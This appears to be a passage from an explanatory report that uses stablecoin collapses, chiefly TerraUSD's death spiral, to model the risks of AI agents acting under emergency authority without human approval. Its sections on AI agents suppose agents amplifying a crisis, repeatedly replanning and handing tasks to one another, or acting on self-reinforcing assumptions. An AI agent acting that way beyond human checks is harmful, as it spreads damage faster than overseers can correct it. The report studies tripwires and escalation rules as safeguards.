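# How automated stabilizers amplify crises: stablecoin collapses as a model for AI agents with emergency authority

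## What automated stabilizers do and how they can make a crisis worse

An automated stabilizer is a system that measures a quantity and acts by rule to bring it back to a target. Examples include thermostats, cruise control, and the programs that hold certain digital currencies at a price of one dollar. Most stabilizers work well, but a few have made a crisis worse by reacting quickly to a signal that their own actions were changing.

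People most want machines to act without waiting for them in emergencies, which is also when a wrong automatic action spreads fastest. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) describes a cyberattack on an electricity grid. The defending system may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to prevent cascading failures, but regulatory procedures take minutes or longer. In the arrangement the paper describes, people approve the system's design and limits beforehand, and nobody authorizes the individual action when it happens.

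Emergency authority is permission for an automated system to act in a crisis without prior human approval. A fire sprinkler has it, and an AI agent, meaning software that uses an AI model to plan and then acts through other programs, could have it over servers, payments or power lines. Whoever grants the authority can attach conditions. A tripwire is a preset condition that, when met, stops, slows or hands over automated action. An escalation rule specifies when a decision passes to a person, who that person is, and what happens until they answer.

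Six cybersecurity agencies from five countries report in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that AI agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defense. They advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out emergency authority over a power grid.

### The parts of a control loop

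A thermostat has all the important parts of an automated stabilizer. The target is the temperature on the dial, and the sensor is a thermometer. A rule turns the heating on when the room is colder than the target and off when it is warmer. *ECE 486 Control Systems*, a set of University of Illinois course notes, calls such a rule the control law. The furnace is the actuator, the part that changes the room's temperature.

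The last part is delay. Radiators take time to warm up and the thermometer takes time to register the change, so a furnace that runs until the thermometer reaches the target has already made too much heat. Karl Åström and Richard Murray note in the introductory chapter of their textbook on feedback systems that a good thermostat compensates by switching the heater off early. Otherwise, the temperature swings back and forth around the target.

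These parts form a feedback loop, in which each action changes the signal that decides the next one. The loop stabilizes when it shrinks a deviation and amplifies when it enlarges one, and the same machine can do both.

A portable air conditioner cools a room by pumping heat out of the window through a hose. If the hose slips off, that heat goes back into the room, along with the motor's heat. As the temperature rises, the thermostat correctly follows its rule and runs the compressor harder, which heats the room further. A better thermometer would not help, and a more powerful compressor would heat the room sooner. If the hose only leaks a little, the machine still cools the room, but less well. As the leak grows, it reaches a point where the returning heat outweighs the cooling, and beyond that point each attempt to lower the temperature raises it.

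Åström and Murray warn that ordinary cause-and-effect reasoning is unreliable in a feedback loop, because each part influences the other, and that feedback can produce oscillations "or even runaway behavior." The loop gain is how much further change one unit of change causes after one trip around the loop. A disturbance dies away if the loop gain is below one and grows if it is one or above.

### How a stablecoin holds its price

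A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together, and a crypto token is an asset whose owners and transfers are recorded in that ledger. The prices of most tokens, including bitcoin, swing widely. A stablecoin is a token meant to hold a fixed price, called its peg, which is usually one dollar. People use stablecoins to park money between trades and to make payments. *Stablecoins* (Mahrous, Caprolu and Di Pietro, 2025) puts the combined value of all stablecoins above $200 billion in January 2025.

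In the simplest design, a company backs the coins it issues with reserves of dollars or safe short-term debt and redeems each coin for one dollar. If the market price slips to 98 cents, traders can buy coins and redeem them for a dollar each, and their buying raises the price. *What Drives the (In)stability of a Stablecoin?* (Pongmala, Qin and colleagues, 2023) compares this to a central bank defending an exchange rate by using foreign reserves to buy its own currency.

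Other stablecoins are backed by crypto collateral. Users lock up crypto tokens in a lending program and borrow newly issued coins worth less than the collateral. The best-known of these coins is Dai, issued by a system called MakerDAO. When Dai is cheap, borrowers have a reason to buy it and repay their debts at a discount, which pushes the price back up. If the collateral falls too far in value, the program lets other people pay off the debt and take the collateral, a forced sale known as a liquidation.

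An algorithmic stablecoin has few or no outside reserves. Trading incentives written in code are supposed to hold it to its peg. A holder who redeems a coin gets one dollar's worth of a second token, the backing token, which the program creates on the spot and whose price floats. TerraUSD (UST) worked this way, with LUNA as its backing token, until it collapsed in May 2022.

To pay out a dollar's worth of LUNA, the program needs to know LUNA's price, but a program on a blockchain cannot look up prices on an outside exchange by itself. It gets them from a service called an oracle, which is the stabilizer's sensor and, like the thermometer, lags. On Terra, the blockchain that UST ran on, the operators of the computers that kept the ledger voted on prices every 30 seconds. *Market*, Terra's technical description of the exchange program, puts the delay at around a minute and describes it as negligible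 for nearly all practical transactions. To deter quick traders from exploiting out-of-date prices, the developers charged a fee of at least 0.5% on every exchange between a stablecoin and LUNA. The fee rose when many people redeemed at once, so it also worked as a soft rate limit, restraining how much the program would do in a given time.

The documentation for Terra includes a worked trade with UST at 99 cents. With UST at $0.98 and LUNA at, say, $50, it goes like this:

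1. A trader buys 1,000 UST on an exchange for $980.
2. The trader sends them to the program, which counts each one as a dollar, destroys all 1,000 and creates $1,000 worth of LUNA, or 20 tokens. After the minimum fee the trader receives 19.9 tokens, worth $995.
3. The trader sells the LUNA and keeps $15.

The purchase has raised the price of UST slightly, and 1,000 fewer UST now exist. Other traders can repeat the trade until UST reaches about $0.995, where the fee cancels out the profit and the trading stops. The deviation from the peg caused trades that moved the price back toward it.

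The program uses the price of LUNA but doesn't need the market price of UST, because it treats every UST as worth a dollar. Traders notice when UST has slipped below a dollar, and their buying raises its price. Terra therefore relied on outside traders for much of its control loop, and they would do the work only while it was profitable.

The trade also creates 20 new LUNA, which the trader sells. On a quiet day there are plenty of buyers, and the extra supply hardly matters. Mass redemptions can break the peg, even though the developers wrote that the system would keep its price "regardless of market size, volatility, or demand." Suppose many people redeem at once and their sales push LUNA down to $25. The same 1,000 UST now create 40 LUNA, and at $5 they create 200. LUNA owners can see the new supply coming and have reason to sell before it arrives. UST owners can see that the token backing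 UST is losing value, so they redeem too, which creates still more LUNA. In this death spiral, the same trade that restored the peg at $0.98 drives the collapse, without any change to the code.

*SoK* (2025), a review of stablecoin designs, describes the arrangement as sacrificing LUNA to steady UST, and notes that academics had discussed the weakness before the collapse. The mechanism shifted instability from UST to LUNA, the token that was supposed to absorb it.

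Delay also makes matters worse by removing the incentive to defend the peg just when it needs defending. If LUNA is dropping by 3% a minute and the oracle is a minute behind, the program hands out too few tokens, and a trader who expected $995 gets about $965 for coins that cost $980. Something close to this happened with Terra. Cho's *A Token Economics Explanation for the De-Pegging of the Algorithmic Stablecoin* found that Terra undercompensated people who redeemed UST, and that UST's market price followed the lower amount they could actually get.

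*Anatomy of a Run*, by Liu, Makarov and Schoar, sets out three conditions under which the peg can hold: the oracle's price for LUNA is accurate, traders have an incentive to defend the peg, and redemptions do only limited damage to the price of LUNA. They note that in theory even very large redemptions might not affect LUNA's price, if investors had understood all along that every UST was a claim on LUNA and had priced LUNA accordingly. Otherwise, the danger of collapse grows as the total value of UST approaches the total value of LUNA.

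*Defending the Peg* (2026) places the core risk in the way design flaws interact with market behavior, not in the code alone. Such a system is reflexive, meaning that its support depends on confidence in the system itself. *Designing Autonomous Markets for Stablecoin Monetary Policy* (2022) makes a similar point about LUNA, whose value was circular, so nothing guaranteed that speculators would want enough of it to support UST.

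### Stablecoin collapses as evidence about AI agents

Investigators of a stablecoin collapse can read the rules, which the developers published beforehand, and the blockchain's record of what the rules did. For most other automated failures, they have only the logs that the operator kept and chose to release. *Runs on Algorithmic Stablecoins* (Adams and Ibert, 2022), a Federal Reserve study of the collapse of the stablecoin IRON, identifies this visibility as what distinguishes a digital run from earlier ones. For Terra, Liu and colleagues assembled 228 million transactions, with 1.8 million records of exchanges through the program and 367 million oracle votes, so the data include both the system's actions (the exchanges) and its sensor readings (the votes). The record has gaps, because trades on ordinary exchanges happen off the blockchain and many accounts have no known owner. Liu and colleagues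 had to get exchange trades from a data company and work out the owners of some accounts themselves.

The programs also ran without human approval, the feature that matters most for emergency authority. Terra collapsed in three days, but people could change its rules only through a week-long vote, which began once a proposal had attracted a large enough deposit.

Extending this analysis from these programs to AI agents is an inference, and it could be wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent in terms of goals, information inputs, a model that picks actions, and privileges to carry them out, which correspond closely to target, sensor, rule and actuator. They also describe a hypothetical amplifying loop in which a small flaw makes several agents keep replanning and handing tasks to one another until the extra traffic strains the system. INSS's *Losing the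 Loop*, an essay from a US military research institute, argues that an autonomous decision loop can become self-referential and reinforce its own assumptions, but it gives no measured case.

There are two good reasons to doubt that stablecoin collapses are a good model for AI agents. First, Terra's program could do only one thing, whereas an agent, as Yazdinejad and colleagues define it, weighs the context and chooses among several permitted responses. It might notice that its corrections were making things worse and stop, but it might also make a wider range of mistakes. Second, a stablecoin's value depends on people's confidence in it, while the capacity of most equipment, such as a power line, does not.

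Both doubts can be tested. If stabilizers also amplify disruptions in cloud services and power grids, which have no token or speculators, then the problem comes from the structure of the feedback loop and is not specific to finance. If AI agents in experiments reliably recognize the effects of their own actions and back off, the comparison between stablecoins and AI agents is much weaker.

The financial episodes that supply most of the detail are these:

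| Episode | Date | What the automatic rule did |
|---|---|---|
| US stock market crash | October 1987 | Programs meant to limit investors' losses sold stock-index futures as prices fell |
| Flash crash | May 2010 | A program working through a large sell order sold faster as trading volume rose |
| Dai in the "Black Thursday" crash | March 2020 | Liquidations sold off borrowers' collateral, and borrowers rushed to buy Dai to avoid them |
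| IRON | June 2021 | Redemptions created new TITAN, its backing token, while TITAN was falling |
| TerraUSD | May 2022 | Redemptions created new LUNA while LUNA was falling |
| USDC and Dai | March 2023 | A program kept exchanging Dai and USDC one for one after USDC had lost its peg |
| Crypto market crash | October 2025 | Exchanges closed profitable positions by force to cover losses that bankrupt ones had left |

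For the stablecoins, the main evidence is transaction records, which show the order of events to within seconds but not people's motives. *In the Shadow of Bank Runs* (Du, Sonawane and Watsky, 2025) uses such records to trace how trouble at USDC, a coin with cash reserves, spread to Dai through automatic exchanges. Mathematical models can isolate the condition under which a loop reverses, but they simplify how people behave. According to *Improving DeFi Mechanisms with Dynamic Games and Optimal Control* (2024), researchers have used them to predict at least one event, the rush to buy Dai in March 2020.

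Studies of trading halts provide evidence on whether stopping a market calms it. Incident reports from cloud companies and grid operators cover computer networks and physical systems, but the organization that had the failure often writes them. Experiments on AI agents are the most direct evidence, but also the newest and the furthest from real emergencies.

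## Mathematical models of when stabilizing feedback reverses

Suppose that holders redeem $100 million of an algorithmic stablecoin. Sales of the new backing tokens lower the token's price, which persuades other holders to redeem another $50 million. That causes a third round of $25 million, then a fourth of $12.5 million. Each dollar redeemed leads to 50 cents of further redemptions, so the loop gain, g, is 0.5. If the first redemption is R, the total is

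R + gR + g²R + g³R + …

Multiplying this sum by g turns each term into the next one. Subtracting the result from the original sum leaves only R, so the total times (1 − g) equals R, and the total is R/(1 − g). For the $100 million redemption, the total is $200 million, but with a gain of 0.9 it would be $1 billion.

A small change in the gain matters much more when the gain is near one. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.55 adds about $22 million to total redemptions, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds $1 billion. At a gain of one, each round of redemptions is as large as the one before. At 1.1, the first twenty rounds total $5.7 billion, and redemptions end only when the coins run out or somebody stops the program.

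Let M be the total market value of the backing token and S the value of the stablecoins outstanding. Suppose that selling 1% of M lowers the token's price by p%, and that a 1% fall in the price leads holders to redeem h% of the stablecoins. One redeemed dollar then causes g = p × h × S/M dollars of further redemptions, so the gain g rises with p, h and S and falls as M rises.

If a token is worth $20 billion and the stablecoins are worth $10 billion, with p = 2 and h = 0.5, then redeeming $100 million means selling 0.5% of the token's value, which lowers its price by 1%. In response, holders redeem 0.5% of the stablecoins, or $50 million. The gain is 0.5, as in the opening example.

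A thin market has few buyers waiting, so the same sale moves the price further. If p rises from 2 to 3.6, the gain rises to 0.9. The gain is also higher when the debt is large relative to the token's value. A general slump in crypto prices that halves M doubles the gain from 0.5 to 1 before anyone redeems a coin. UST peaked at about $18 billion and LUNA at over $40 billion, according to Mahrous and colleagues, so S/M was below one half if we compare the peaks. The remaining quantity, h, is the hardest to estimate because it depends on how frightened people are.

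### What delay does

A stabilizer can also make things worse by pushing in the right direction too late. Let x be the deviation from the target, in cents, and suppose that at each step the stabilizer subtracts k times the deviation it measures. With an up-to-date reading,

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t).

Each step multiplies the deviation by (1 − k), so it dies away if k is between 0 and 2. If the reading is one step old, the rule becomes

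x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1),

and the deviation dies away only if k is between 0 and 1. The table starts with a deviation of 10 cents, which was also the reading one step earlier.

| Step | k = 1.5, current reading | k = 1.5, old reading | k = 0.5, old reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −5 | −5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −20 | 0 |
| 3 | −1.25 | −12.5 | −2.5 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 17.5 | −2.5 |
| 5 | −0.31 | 36.25 | −1.25 |
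| 6 | 0.16 | 10 | 0 |
| 7 | −0.08 | −44.4 | 0.63 |

The third column starts to go wrong at step 2, when the price is already 5 cents past the target but the stabilizer still uses the old reading of 10 and subtracts another 15.

Substituting x(t) = zᵗ into the delayed rule gives z² − z + k = 0, and the Jury test, a standard stability check, then gives the exact limit on k. *Design an Algorithmic Stablecoin based on a Predictive PID Controller* (Zhao, Ching and Wong, 2026) applies this test to a stablecoin. For an equation of the form z² + az + b = 0, the deviation dies away if b is between −1 and 1 and the size of a is less than 1 + b. Here a is −1 and b is k, so k must be between 0 and 1. If k is exactly 1, the deviation cycles forever.

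Weaker corrections fix this kind of instability, but not a death spiral, where the correction pushes the wrong way and k is in effect negative. With k at −0.2, a deviation of 10 grows to 12 and then 14.4. With k at −0.1, it still grows, to 11 and then 12.1. A rate limit can therefore fix a stabilizer that overreacts, but if the stabilizer's effect has reversed, the limit only slows the spiral, unless buyers return in the extra time.

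Designers sometimes add delay on purpose. *(In)Stability for the Blockchain* (Klages-Mundt and Minca, 2019) describes a one-hour delay before new prices took effect in Dai. The delay gave people time to respond if someone tampered with the oracle, but it also meant that untampered prices were an hour old when they took effect.

### The dispute over dilution

The formula for the gain includes p, the effect of new backing tokens on the price, though people disagree about whether there has to be one. Suppose there are 400 million LUNA at $50 each, worth $20 billion in total, and $10 billion of stablecoins.

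On one view, LUNA buyers ignore the stablecoin holders' claim and value all LUNA tokens together at $20 billion, however many there are. If holders of $10 billion of stablecoins all redeem at once, they must receive half of that value, so the program has to double the number of tokens and the price falls to $25. With $18 billion of stablecoins, the original LUNA owners keep only $2 billion and the price falls to $5. Full redemption is possible only if LUNA's market value exceeds the debt, so with $20 billion of stablecoins, no number of new tokens is enough.

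That limit assumes everyone redeems at once. If redemptions arrive gradually and new buyers keep LUNA's total value at $20 billion throughout, the program can redeem the full $20 billion of stablecoins, and LUNA's price falls to about $18. But the buyers would have to invest another $20 billion while the price fell by nearly two thirds.

On the other view, buyers value the whole system at $30 billion, subtract the $10 billion that stablecoin holders can claim, and pay $20 billion for the 400 million LUNA, or $50 each. When everyone redeems, 200 million new LUNA replace the claim. The 600 million LUNA then share $30 billion, so the price is still $50. If the stablecoins were worth $20 billion, LUNA would start at $25, and full redemption would leave it at $25. The program fails only if stablecoin holders' claims exceed the value of the whole system, so the point where stablecoins and LUNA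 are worth the same, at $15 billion each, has no special significance.

So when UST's market value overtook LUNA's in May 2022, the system had passed the point of no return on the first view, but on the second the crossing meant little by itself. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the two views differ on where the $30 billion comes from. The total can survive a mass redemption if people value the blockchain for reasons unrelated to the stablecoin, but redemptions destroy part of it if people value LUNA largely because UST is popular. If redeeming $10 billion of UST also wipes $10 billion off the value of the system, the original LUNA owners are left with $10 billion and the price is $25, as on the first view.

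### Models of runs

*A Luna-tic Stablecoin Crash* (Uhlig, 2022) starts close to the second view. If enough traders are indifferent between LUNA and other cryptocurrencies, they absorb the new tokens, and redemptions need not move LUNA's price. Uhlig suggests that Terra's founders may have had this in mind.

LUNA's price took days to collapse. This puzzles economists because rational traders who saw a run coming should have marked the price down immediately. In Uhlig's model, they hold back because at every moment there is some chance that redemptions will stop and LUNA's total value will return to a normal level. Buyers weigh that chance against the dilution from new tokens still to be issued.

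In the resulting formula, LUNA's price when redemptions begin is roughly (1 − α) times its normal price, where α is the total amount that traders expect holders to redeem, divided by LUNA's normal market value. If α is 0.5, LUNA loses half its price before anyone redeems a coin. In the data, LUNA similarly fell by roughly half before most redemptions took place. In this model, the initial drop depends on expected redemptions relative to what LUNA would be worth if the run ended, and neither is visible on the blockchain.

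UST holders in the model differ in how much they value the coin. Each redeems once the probability that the program will shut down passes a personal threshold. Uhlig infers that most of those who redeemed waited until that probability was rather high. About 60% of the coins were still in circulation after redemptions stopped.

This is an interpretation of the crash, not a test of the theory, because Uhlig infers the chance of recovery from the prices themselves and acknowledges that suitable values can always make the theory fit. In the main numerical example, which has a 5% chance of recovery per hour, only about 0.004% of runs end in collapse. The model therefore shows that a gradual crash is compatible with rational traders, but not that Terra's traders were rational.

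Uhlig takes LUNA's normal value as given, while *Can Stablecoins be Stable?* (d'Avernas, Maurin and Vandeweyer, 2022) derives it from demand for the stablecoin. In its model, a platform issues stablecoins and a second token that works like a share in the business. People benefit from holding the stablecoin only while it keeps its peg, and the share is worth the platform's expected profit from issuing stablecoins in future.

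After a small drop in demand, the platform sells new shares and uses the money to buy back stablecoins. A large drop also destroys much of the platform's expected profit, so it cannot raise enough even by diluting the existing owners completely. This is the difficult case in the dispute over dilution, because the event that makes people redeem also reduces the value of the shares sold to pay them.

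The stablecoin can also fail even if nobody can alter the code. The model always has an equilibrium, meaning a set of expectations that confirm one another, in which both tokens are worth zero. If people expect a coin to be worthless, nobody wants it, which makes it worthless. Outside collateral helps because it has value whatever people expect of the coin.

In the version published in *Management Science*, d'Avernas, Maurin and Vandeweyer (2026) conclude that algorithmic backing can make economic sense but is more fragile than collateral. They also find that unchangeable code makes a peg more stable, because an issuer who can change the rules has a reason not to buy coins back when demand drops. This is an argument against letting people easily override an automated stabilizer, but unchangeable code also keeps running through a death spiral.

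### Growth and rational Ponzi games

D'Avernas and colleagues find that demand for a coin without collateral must grow over time, because income from new coins has to cover what the shareholders lose when they defend the peg. They connect this requirement with the common complaint that algorithmic stablecoins are Ponzi schemes, which pay earlier investors with money from later ones.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Rational Ponzi Game in Algorithmic Stablecoin*, take the complaint seriously but point out that a Ponzi scheme need not cheat anyone if it can continue forever. Economists call this a rational Ponzi game. It has two conditions:

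1. The borrower never fully repays. In mathematical terms, the debt's value in today's money stays above zero however far ahead one looks, so the debt has to keep growing about as fast as interest accumulates.
2. Nobody ends up worse off, and at least one participant gains.

Fu and colleagues judge that two-token coins such as UST can hardly meet these conditions, because both tokens fall together once a death spiral starts. They are more hopeful about Ampleforth, a coin that adjusts the number of coins in every wallet once a day. A wallet with 100 coins gets 10 more if the price is $1.10, and loses some if the price is below a dollar.

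Their evidence is weak on both counts. It consists of about six months of market data for three coins, and the case against UST rests heavily on its collapse. They observe that Ampleforth's daily adjustment does not itself change a wallet's value. The value still rises and falls between adjustments, though, and they concede that holding the coin is no different from holding an ordinary cryptocurrency. The claim about the need for growth is better supported, because d'Avernas and colleagues reach it separately.

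### Models of coins with reserves or collateral

Reserves weaken the death spiral but don't prevent other feedback loops. Li and Mayer (2025), in *Financial Intermediation with Fragile Seigniorage*, model a company that holds risky reserves and can let its coin slip below a dollar. The company earns seigniorage, the profit from issuing money that people want to hold. After losses on the reserves, it may abandon the peg to protect what is left of them. Abandoning the peg makes the coin less useful and cuts seigniorage just when the company needs income to recover. The result is an "instability trap," in which the coin stays off its peg for a long time.

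In a classic bank run, depositors race because the bank pays in full until its money is gone. Li and Mayer's model produces run-like behavior without that promise. They also find that safer reserves can make a broken peg more likely, because a company with risky reserves has more reason to fear the trap and avoids it by buying back coins early. Requiring the company to hold more of its own capital removes this paradox by making it less dependent on seigniorage. Requiring perfectly safe reserves as well adds only a little stability. In their calibration to Tether, the largest stablecoin, the two rules together cut the supply of coins by 73% to 88%.

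In *A Theoretical Approach to Stablecoin Design via Price Windows*, Molinet and Filos-Ratsikas study backed coins that anyone can buy or redeem at constant prices. They show that without a further stabilizing mechanism, such a coin cannot be stable in both the short and long term unless its reserves are already stable. One danger is that a speculator drains the reserves through repeated arbitrage.

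Klages-Mundt and Minca's 2019 model of coins like Dai has a holder who wants to keep a fixed dollar amount in the coin and a speculator who represents all the borrowers. The speculator locks up Ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and issues coins against it. The Ether must be worth at least 1.5 times the debt. The model takes Ether's price as given, and the coin's price is the holder's dollar demand divided by the number of coins.

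The system is stable as long as the collateral limit does not bind. The speculator expects Ether to rise, so they issue slightly more coins than the holder wants at a dollar, and the coin settles just below its peg. If the expected return is about 0.6% a day, the coin settles at $0.994, and the gap between its price and that level roughly halves each day.

The system can become unstable once the limit binds. If Ether falls, the speculator has to sell some and buy back coins to reduce the debt. Buying back coins makes them scarcer and more expensive, so canceling the next dollar of debt takes more than a dollar of Ether. Klages-Mundt and Minca work through an example in which the holder always wants $100 worth of coins:

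| Step | Ether price | Coins bought back | Coins left | Coin price | Ether left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $85 | – | 100.6 | $0.994 | 1.800 |
| 1 | $83 | 3.1 | 97.5 | $1.026 | 1.761 |
| 2 | $82 | 4.1 | 93.4 | $1.071 | 1.708 |
| 3 | $81 | 4.6 | 88.8 | $1.126 | 1.644 |

Ether falls by less than 5% and the coin rises by 13%. At step 3 the speculator would need to buy back only about 3.4 coins if each cost a dollar, but at the actual price must buy back 4.6, about a third more. Traders who move their money into the coin for safety make the spiral worse, because they compete for the coins that borrowers need.

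A safeguard that stops the system when the coin falls below a dollar would not trigger during this spiral, because the coin's price stays at or above a dollar while its collateral drains away.

Klages-Mundt and Minca also simulated 10,000 paths of 1,000 days each for speculators with different attitudes to risk. Stricter limits on a speculator's own risk could make the coin more volatile without making the system safer. The date of failure depended mostly on what happened to Ether. The liquidation penalties that borrowers pay can amplify the spiral, so they suggest collecting fees in good times and dropping them automatically in a crisis.

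The evidence for an unstable region in the 2019 model comes from simulations. In *While Stability Lasts*, Klages-Mundt and Minca (2020) prove that one exists. They keep the single speculator and the fixed dollar demand, but the speculator now also accounts for the cost of a future liquidation, including its effect on the coin's price.

In the stable region, the speculator is expected to issue more coins, and large deviations are rare. One example assumes that Ether's expected return is 50% a year and that each day there is a 0.1% chance of a fall that would use up all the collateral. The probability that the coin moves more than 10 cents from its peg before leaving the stable region is then at most 4.2%. In the spiral region, the coin's supply is expected to shrink and its price to rise. A fall in collateral or more pessimistic expectations about Ether can push the system into this region.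 If two systems differ only in how much collateral they hold, the one with less can be proven to have a more variable coin price at the next step.

These results depend on holders being slow to sell when the coin becomes expensive. If holders readily sold at a dollar, or if unlimited new speculators were ready to issue coins, the spiral would not start. Klages-Mundt and Minca argue that real holders are slow to sell because many coins are held in lending programs and the blockchain becomes congested in a crisis. Even in the ideal cases, the coin becomes unstable if people expect Ether to fall, because nobody then wants to borrow against it.

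The 2019 paper described the spiral nine months before the Dai crisis of March 2020, which is the best evidence that such models can be useful. It did not predict when the spiral would happen or how large it would be.

### Whether better controllers would help

Perhaps a less crude controller would have held Terra's peg. The PID controllers used in factories respond to the present error (proportional), the sum of past errors (integral), and how fast the error is changing (derivative). A controller that also forecasts can make up for some of its sensor's delay.

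Zhao and colleagues designed a stablecoin, Conttsus, on this principle. It has a target range of $0.995 to $1.005 instead of a single price. Each day a statistical model forecasts the next price from the last month of data, and the controller uses the forecast to adjust the supply of coins.

They ran 24 simulations, starting from different months of price data for UST and Ampleforth. Without shocks, the price settled in every run. They then added random shocks that raised or lowered demand by 20%, and the controller returned the price to the range after each one. In the run they report in detail, the average error was 1.3 cents with the controller and 10.4 cents with a fixed supply.

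Much of this success comes from how the traders are simulated. Zhao and colleagues assume a constant price elasticity of −1.3, so when the price falls by 1%, traders want 1.3% more coins. In a run, a falling price makes people want fewer coins, so a run cannot start in this model. The UST data also end on April 30, 2022, a week before the run on UST began.

The assumption matters because, with the controller settings from the simulations, the paper's stability conditions fail once a 1% fall in price makes people want about 1.6% fewer coins, even with perfect forecasts. The conditions hold when demand falls less sharply, so the controller could cope with some loss of confidence. But the design also reduces supply by restricting how many coins people can trade. Holders who expect a restriction have a reason to sell first, and the simulations leave out that reaction.

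Earlier coins used feedback too. Rai, which builds on Dai's design, has a controller that adjusts the coin's redemption price in response to its market price, and it can impose a negative interest rate on holders in a crisis. Ampleforth's rule, in the simple form that Fu and colleagues give, changes the supply by the same percentage as the price deviation. This corresponds to k = 1 in the delay example, which is ideal if the price reading is current but on the edge of instability if it is one step old. Ampleforth adjusts once a day using the average price over the past 24 hours, so its reading is partly out of date. Its price has been highly volatile, though delay may not be the main reason.

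Better control can therefore deal with delay and overreaction. It cannot supply buyers, and a death spiral is a shortage of buyers.

### What the models leave out

Nobody knows the loop gain of a real system in advance. Operators can use data from calm markets to estimate how the price responds to ordinary sales and how holders respond to ordinary news, but both responses change in a panic. An operator could calculate a gain of 0.5 from a year of good data, and the actual gain could exceed one the next day.

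The models also simplify the market. Klages-Mundt and Minca model one speculator, whereas Dai had many, each with a different liquidation point. In their model, liquidations do not affect the price of Ether, although they expect that large forced sales would lower it and strengthen the spiral. Their simulations use daily time steps, but a fall in the real price can trigger a wave of liquidations within an hour.

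Most importantly, the models above leave out the way real traders watch one another. Traders in the models respond to prices, probabilities and expected profits, and none of them copies a large holder's transaction on seeing it. Liu and colleagues found that after a few large UST holders changed their positions on May 7, 2022, other large traders followed, and that the public blockchain sped up the run by letting investors monitor each other. They also found that the system was so complex that even insiders had difficulty seeing the risk build up.

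## Transaction records of the TerraUSD collapse

To reconstruct the collapse of UST, Liu and colleagues ran their own copy of the Terra blockchain and extracted 657 million log entries, covering October 2020 to May 15, 2022. More than half of the entries are oracle votes, and the rest include token transfers and the results of running programs. For each transfer, they recorded the time, the sending and receiving addresses, the token and the amount. They calculated what each address held on a given day by adding later transfers to saved snapshots of all balances. They also collected UST trades from the Ethereum blockchain and trading data from 19 ordinary exchanges.

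Liu and colleagues matched addresses to owners where they could, using labels from two data companies, forum posts and published code. They counted only net transfers because raw totals can mislead. For example, one loan-management program repaid a debt of 16.2 million UST and immediately borrowed it all again to increase the loan by 1,047 UST. One person can still own several addresses, so the records show what accounts did more reliably than what people did.

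### Anchor's 19.5% interest rate

By May 2022 about 18.5 billion UST existed. Depositors kept around 12 billion of them in Anchor, a savings and lending program developed by Terraform Labs, the company behind Terra. Anchor paid 19.5% a year, while two similar programs on Ethereum paid 2–3% on the main stablecoins.

A lender normally earns what it pays depositors by charging borrowers. Anchor's annual borrowing rate was

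2% + 42% × (outstanding loans ÷ outstanding deposits).

If borrowers take half of Anchor's deposits at 23% interest, Anchor earns only 11.5% on its total deposits. To earn 19.5% from interest alone, it would have had to lend about two thirds of its deposits at nearly 30%. Anchor also kept the rewards on borrowers' collateral, but from December 2021 its payments to depositors far exceeded its income.

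Anchor also gave borrowers free tokens. Liu and colleagues found that, after accounting for these tokens, borrowing always cost less than depositing earned. Users could therefore borrow UST, deposit it again and keep the difference, and such loans often made up as much as 60% of the total. By April 2022 the subsidy was $6 million a day. Terraform and the Luna Foundation Guard, a reserve fund that Terraform's founder Do Kwon launched in January 2022, added about $580 million to Anchor in two injections. They raised the money by exchanging LUNA for new UST.

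Terraform was creating UST to pay the interest that made people want UST. Creating UST also destroyed LUNA, which probably supported LUNA's price and made UST look better backed than it was.

Anchor increased the loop gain by making the stablecoin debt large relative to the value of LUNA and by attracting depositors who held UST mainly for the interest and had little reason to stay if the peg was in doubt. Some depositors were very large, with just 109 addresses holding 5 billion UST, so the share of coins redeemed in a scare would depend heavily on what the owners of those addresses did.

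Holders of Anchor's own token voted on the interest rate. They had little reason to cut it, because they earned more when deposits grew, while LUNA owners bore much of the risk. In March 2022 they approved gradual cuts of up to 1.5 percentage points a month, starting on May 1. By then LUNA had been falling for weeks from its April 5 peak of $119, and depositors were leaving Anchor faster and joining more slowly. The run began six days after the cuts started.

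### The hidden rescue of May 2021

UST had already lost its peg a year earlier. On May 19, 2021, China announced a crackdown on cryptocurrencies and LUNA fell from $16 to $4, which brought its total value close to UST's. Wealthier depositors withdrew from Anchor while smaller ones kept adding money. By May 24, traders had sold a net 25 million UST on Curve, an Ethereum exchange used mainly for stablecoins, and UST was trading 10% below a dollar. The price then recovered, and Kwon said Terra's program had restored it.

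In the transaction records, Liu and colleagues found four addresses that bought a combined 135 million UST on Curve during the episode. They also found that Terraform itself made nearly all the redemptions through the program that exchanged UST for new LUNA. Terraform presumably kept the LUNA it received, which would have interrupted the feedback loop between redemptions and LUNA's falling price, because new LUNA does not push down the price if nobody sells it.

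The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says in *Crypto-Enabled Fraudster Sentenced For Orchestrating $40 Billion Fraud* that the program failed to restore the peg on its own, so Kwon arranged for a trading firm to secretly buy large amounts of UST to prop up the price. Liu and colleagues, drawing on a lawsuit by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), identify the firm as Jump Trading and put its net purchases at more than 62 million UST.

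Investors who knew nothing of this saw a system that had survived a severe test. Withdrawals from Anchor subsided, and new depositors began to arrive again. In the 2022 collapse, older addresses lost more than newer ones of similar size and trading experience. Liu and colleagues suggest that some owners of the older addresses may have trusted the system because they had seen it recover.

Many users blamed the lost peg on the limit on redemptions, which they thought had kept traders from correcting the price. Terra's voters responded by raising the limit from $20 million to $135 million a day. They took the peg's recovery as a reason to expand redemptions, although redemptions had just failed to hold the peg and the recovery had come from elsewhere.

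### How the redemption limit worked

The developers had added the limit to protect the oracle, not to slow a run. Without it, a trader could sell LUNA on outside exchanges to lower its price and then redeem UST for a large number of cheap LUNA. The trader could then buy more LUNA to push the price back up and exchange the tokens for more UST than they started with. A fee that rose with volume made this unprofitable.

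The program calculated the fee with a virtual pool, which consisted of two imaginary balances, one of UST and one of LUNA. It kept the product of the two balances constant. Cho compares the virtual pool to the pools that some blockchain exchanges use for trading.

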